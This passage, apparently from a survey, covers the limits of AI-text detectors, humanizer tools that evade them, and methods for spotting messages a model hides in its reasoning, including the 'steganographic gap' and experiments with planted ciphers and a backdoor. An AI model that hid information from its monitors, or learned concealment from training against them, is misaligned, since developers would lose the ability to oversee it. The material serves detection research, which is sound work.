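The sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. It is also the largest possible gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate, so the best detector has a P_E of ½ (1 − TV).

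Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit on the AUROC, which is another name for the AUC: the probability that a random machine text scores above a random human one. At a false-alarm rate F, no detector can catch more than F + TV of the machine texts. The area under that line, capped at 1, gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, the AUROC can't exceed 0.68, and a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate catches at most 21% of machine texts. Most detectors would do worse. For example, if the scores of human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width with a TV of 0.2, the AUROC is 0.64 and the monitor catches about 3%.

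Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models became better at imitating people, but acknowledged that it is hard to estimate from samples. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single text. Pooled detection can also be applied to authors, for example by checking all of a social-media account's posts to see whether it is a bot. Unless people and machines write with exactly the same probabilities, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single text. In the bell-curve example, 25 independent posts raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.96, and the share of bots caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 3% to 58%.

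In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, pooling alone should have raised it only to about 0.81, so the way they built the pairs probably helped too. They also show that a monitor needs more texts when the texts depend on one another, as posts on one topic do. Pooling helps little when a teacher has only one essay to judge. Even with many texts, a writer's unusual style may shift every score in the same direction, as an unfamiliar camera does in steganalysis.

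The two papers differ less on the mathematics than on how large TV is in practice. Detector results give some evidence of its size, because an AUROC of 0.99 is possible only if TV is at least 0.86. But a detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, since a better detector may exist.

### Detectors before and after rewriting

The best detectors of 2025 were very accurate on ordinary machine text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four leading models. The passages came from six genres, including news, novels and restaurant reviews. Pangram, the most accurate detector, flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of machine passages for any combination of genre and model. Its AUROC was close to 1, so the total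 variation distance (TV) between the human and machine text must have been large.

Jabarian and Imas chose these thresholds separately for each genre, using the test passages themselves. Pangram's ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Choosing thresholds this way favours every detector in the comparison. But Pangram was also the only detector that stayed accurate when they capped the false-alarm rate at 0.5%.

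Text that someone has rewritten to avoid detection is a harder test. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues had a model paraphrase machine-written news articles several times over. The AUROC of DetectGPT, which looks for patterns in the probabilities a language model gives a text, fell from 0.965 to 0.252. A value below 0.5 means it tended to rate the paraphrases as more human than the human articles. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an OpenAI classifier caught 60% of the paraphrased texts, down from 100% before paraphrasing. Human raters still gave one of the top two marks to 89% of the paraphrases for grammar and text quality, and to 70% for preserving the content.

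Companies now sell programs called humanizers that do this kind of rewriting. The table combines results from four studies:

- For the student essays, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, used commercial humanizers. All three work for Pangram's developer.
- For the research abstracts, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a humanizer called Undetectable AI.
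- For the news, stories and web text, Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had each model rewrite its own output, without trying to evade anything.
- For the government texts, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, used an open humanizer with 12 billion parameters.

| Text | Detector | False alarms | Caught before rewriting | Caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | GPTZero | 5% | 99.7% | 60.0% |
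| Student essays | Binoculars | 5% | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| Research abstracts | Pangram 3.2 | 0% | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| Research abstracts | GPTZero | 0% | 55.8% | 4.0% |
| News, stories and web text | Fast-DetectGPT | 1% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| News, stories and web text | Binoculars | 1% | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Government texts | Jev | 5% | 72.8% | 56.5% |
| Government texts | Binoculars | 5% | 5.4% | 8.2% |

Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Jev is a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, in this case "Who produced this text?"

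On the abstracts, one humanizer reduced Pangram's detection rate from 80.6% to 1.5%. Pangram's false-alarm rate of 0% was measured on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would flag none of those abstracts about one time in twenty, so Pangram's true rate may be slightly above zero.

Even before humanizing, Binoculars caught 94% of machine text in two studies but only 5% in Wang and colleagues' study. There, models had reworded human passages, with instructions to keep the facts and write in a stereotypical AI style. Perrone and Romano similarly found that when a model rewrote a human text, Binoculars caught 15% of the results and Fast-DetectGPT 31%. Both detectors seem to respond partly to who first composed the text and partly to how heavily a model has reworked it. On rewrites by models from 2026, both did worse than guessing, with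 AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39.

Rewriting can also make a text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light paraphrasing by a small model did this to ChatGPT's answers, because the paraphraser added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting moved the scores towards the human range, but on one of the two datasets every detector's AUROC stayed at or above 0.857.

An evader who trains against one detector may still be caught by another, as steganographers found with images. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports that training a model against Fast-DetectGPT lowered that detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. A detector that compares writing style with a few known examples was much harder to fool.

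Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues checked the output of 11 commercial tools for numbers, names and passages in quotation marks. Each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most changes were to quoted passages, which were often sample phrases rather than anyone's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The tools that evaded detectors best did not reliably do more damage.

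### Retraining on humanized text

Masrour and colleagues trained one detector without humanized text and another with 0.68% of its training data made up of humanized text, repeated 18 times. They also ran human essays through the humanizers and kept the "human" label, so the second detector had to learn to ignore the humanizers' traces rather than treat them as evidence of machine writing.

At the default threshold, retraining raised the share of humanized machine essays caught from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.27% to 3.4%. When the original and retrained detectors were both set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the share caught rose only from 95.7% to 98.3%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from flagging more essays overall, although retraining still cut misses by more than half at the same false-alarm rate.

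The researchers then attacked their own detector. They collected humanized essays that had passed it and trained GPT-4o to rewrite text in the same way. Without further retraining, the detector still caught 93.2% of the rewritten texts at its default threshold. But the attack was much weaker than Tang and colleagues' gradient method for images, because GPT-4o only imitated essays that had already passed.

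Detectors retrained against the humanizers of early 2025 could still be evaded. Karr and colleagues' results show that a 2026 version of Undetectable AI could get nearly everything past Pangram 3.2, at least for abstracts. Masrour and colleagues had placed the same product in their lowest tier for writing quality. In October 2026, however, its output fared worst among the 11 tools that Wang and colleagues compared. Seven commercial detectors gave it an average human probability of only 0.13, while the best tool, WriteHuman, scored 0.96. The two studies used different texts and perhaps different settings, but part of the explanation is probably that detector companies had caught up with one humanizer and not yet with another.

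New language models cause the same problem even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Pangram acknowledged in 2026 that its detector had labelled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to correct this. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company's next model, Pangram 4, caught 99.66% of AI text in the company's tests, with one false alarm per 24,000 human documents. It also identified the AI content in the output of 13 humanizers. That false-alarm rate is slightly lower than the one Pevný and Ker achieved for images with a detector that missed half of its targets.

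Retraining a detector seems to recover most of the loss in detection for humanizers and models that the company has already seen. An evader with a new tool still has an advantage for weeks or months, so a student could submit an essay before the company retrains its detector.

A detector can flag honest writers more often than evaders. Karr and colleagues had a model polish human-written abstracts dating from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts, but fewer than 2% of the AI rewrites that had gone through the humanizer.

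### Hidden messages without a reference

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of harmful plans. The monitoring would fail if a model could put information into its reasoning that it can use but the monitor can't read.

Classical steganalysis offers little help, because it compares a suspect object with a reference distribution of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting innocent reasoning is circular, because the monitor needs a detector to know which texts contain nothing hidden. Someone monitoring photographs can buy the suspect's model of camera and take reference pictures, but a monitor of AI reasoning has no such independent source, because the model that produces the text is itself the suspect. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies widely among models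 and training methods.

Some monitors instead use a language model to judge whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible. These monitors can flag odd wording that is a harmless by-product of training and miss a hidden message that reads like ordinary text. If the hider used a distribution-preserving method, even comparison with a perfect reference would not reveal the message.

According to earlier work that Anwar and colleagues cite, training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal things. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that detectors reading a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, can recover hidden messages that tests of the output miss.

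### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how useful a text is to its readers instead of how it looks. A model has little reason to hide information that nobody will use, so any hidden information should eventually affect somebody's decisions. Their method compares a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. When a model is suspected of writing coded notes to itself, it is also the receiver.

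Both readers attempt a task with known answers, once without the text and once with it. If accuracy is the measure of success, then

I_rec = receiver's accuracy with the text − receiver's accuracy without it

I_sen = sentinel's accuracy with the text − sentinel's accuracy without it

The steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen. Dividing it by I_rec gives the normalised gap:

1 − I_sen / I_rec

Strictly, each accuracy is the best that a reader of that type could achieve. The experiments estimate it by prompting the models.

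Suppose the task is to say which side of a coin faces up after a series of flips, and the receiver and the sentinel are each right half the time without the text. With the text, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 59%. Their gains are 45 and 9 percentage points, so the gap is 36 points. Dividing that by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.8, which means the sentinel misses four fifths of the benefit the receiver gets from the text. If the sentinel also reached 95%, the gap would be zero, even if the text looked strange.

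The size of the gap depends on the usefulness of the hidden information, not its amount. A single bit that tells another agent whether to go ahead with a plan could produce a large gap, although it would hardly show up in a classical test, while a long hidden message irrelevant to the task would produce no gap.

#### Experiments with planted codes

Current models have only rudimentary skill at hiding information, so Anwar and colleagues inserted the codes themselves. In the simplest experiment, the receiver saw a model's reasoning in plain text, while the sentinel saw a version with some words scrambled by a letter-substitution cipher. When the two readers were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all of them scrambled.

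A second experiment used the coin task. The researchers trained one model to reason with two codewords, "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A second model also learned "East" and "West" as alternatives, and a third learned no code. The normalised gap was close to zero when receiver and sentinel were the same model. It was 0.92 when the receiver used four codewords and the sentinel knew none, 0.29 when the sentinel knew two of the four, and 0.70 when the receiver used two and the sentinel knew neither. The sentinel lacked two codewords in both of the last two cases, so the number of unknown codewords is a poor predictor of how much a reader will understand.

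In the most realistic test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it solved programming problems and inserted a backdoor triggered by a secret input. The readers had to recover the secret input from the reasoning. The gap widened as the training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000.

Making the sentinel reason for longer narrowed the gap, and on the coin task it worked out the codewords more often. Training a small model to paraphrase coded reasoning so that the sentinel could follow it nearly eliminated the gap, without making the text less useful to the receiver.

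In the last experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries. The training data was biased by nationality, and the model learned to write in a negative tone about English applicants and a positive tone about Welsh ones, without mentioning their nationality. Its decisions matched the biased data about 90% of the time, whereas an unbiased comparison of income with expenses would have matched 70%. The gap was not positive, because the sentinel could read the tone as well as the receiver could. By this definition the summaries contained no steganography, although a human reader might easily have missed the bias.

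#### Limits of the gap

Whoever runs the monitor has to choose the right task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words of mathematical reasoning with the letter cipher, which left digits unchanged, so the sentinel could still find the answers and the gap was near zero. On the same texts, the gap was large when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model had detected it was being tested. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of tasks that covers the main threats, but someone still has to think of those threats in advance.

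A positive gap doesn't prove intent either, because a weak sentinel may fail to follow difficult reasoning. A weak sentinel can also make the gap negative, as in the cipher experiment, where a smaller sentinel gained more from lightly scrambled text than the receiver did because it had performed worse without the text. Comparing several sentinels helps distinguish a hidden code from a difference in ability.

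The method works only if the monitor can intercept the text, give it to both readers and safely observe what they do with it. It can miss information that becomes useful only later. A receiver that recognises the test can also hide the benefit it gets from the text. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult to do convincingly if the receiver doesn't know which sentinels it will face, but they did not test this claim. They also report the size of the gap, not how often a detector based on it would wrongly flag a model.

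Anthropic researchers paraphrased a model's reasoning, trained one copy of the base model on the original texts and another on the paraphrases, and compared their performance. If the first copy did better, the original wording might have carried hidden information. Anwar and colleagues object that some codes survive paraphrasing and that a paraphraser may delete legitimate steps, so neither a difference in performance nor the lack of one is easy to interpret.

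### Comparison with the image record

The table sets the two AI cases beside image steganalysis.

| | Hidden messages in images | Machine-written text | Messages hidden by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the source | Good for cameras and software that the monitor can sample | Plenty of older human text, but new models keep appearing | Unlimited samples of the model, none known to be innocent |
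| Last move | Usually decides the round | Often the evader's, until the detector's next update | The developer's, unless training rewards evasion |
| Retraining | Easy with the hiding program | Works for known humanizers and models | Possible only for codes that researchers plant |
| Volume of output | Often a few hundred pictures per sender | From one essay to thousands of posts | Very large, all from one known sender |
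| Access to internals | None | None for outsiders | Complete for the developer |
| Shared keys | Hider and recipient agree on one | The evader needs none, but a provider can use one for a watermark | The model and its reader need a common code |

A developer monitoring its own model is better placed than a warden inspecting photographs. The developer can run the same prompt as often as it likes, pool the results and inspect the activations, whereas a warden could not make a photographer take the same picture a thousand times. Perfectly secure hiding programs also need to control the random draw, which the model cannot do. Ordinary software picks each token, so the model can send a message only by shifting its own probabilities, which the developer can record. But to recognise the shift, the developer needs to know what the probabilities would be in an innocent model.

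A model that leaves coded notes for another copy of itself doesn't need to agree on a key, because both copies have the same weights. But the developer also has those weights and can use a copy as a test reader. In the experiment with GPT-4.1, the gaps were smaller for sentinels from the receiver's model family than for GPT-5 sentinels, perhaps because related models can partly read each other's ciphers.

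Outsiders who judge single texts are in a much weaker position, because they can't see inside the model and the evader can test a text on a public detector before submitting it. The evader's task is also easier than a steganographer's. Someone who hides 13 kilobytes in a photograph must deliver every bit, whereas a student with a humanizer can change every sentence as long as the essay still makes sense. The square root law applies to how much a hider can send, so it doesn't limit this kind of rewriting.

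Providers can improve the odds of detection by taking the hider's role and adding a watermark, a hidden signal created by making the model favour tokens that a secret key selects. Someone who rewrites the text then acts as the active warden and usually evades detection. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for one watermark from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. A provider can also store everything its model writes and search the archive for a match. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) notes that the TV limit doesn't apply to retrieval, because retrieval doesn't depend on how human the text looks. Repeated paraphrasing still reduced retrieval's accuracy from 100% to below 60%.

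When a model hides messages in its output, its main advantage is that a developer who suspects an unknown code has no labelled examples, either covers or stego objects, to train a detector on. The low error rates reported for image steganalysis are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors would work here.

The comparison fails where the categories are unclear. A photograph either contains a message or it doesn't, but a human draft that a model has polished is neither plainly human nor plainly machine-written. Whether flagging it counts as an error depends on the rules of the school or journal. Base rates also differ. Machine-written text is now common in many places, so a few false alarms there do not outnumber the correct flags, whereas in the search of eBay pictures they did. Deliberately hidden messages from models are probably rare, so false alarms would still outnumber correct flags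 in a search for them.

The image detectors all examine the image itself, so none is a close counterpart to the steganographic gap. The nearest precedent is the active warden who uses the recipient as a detector.
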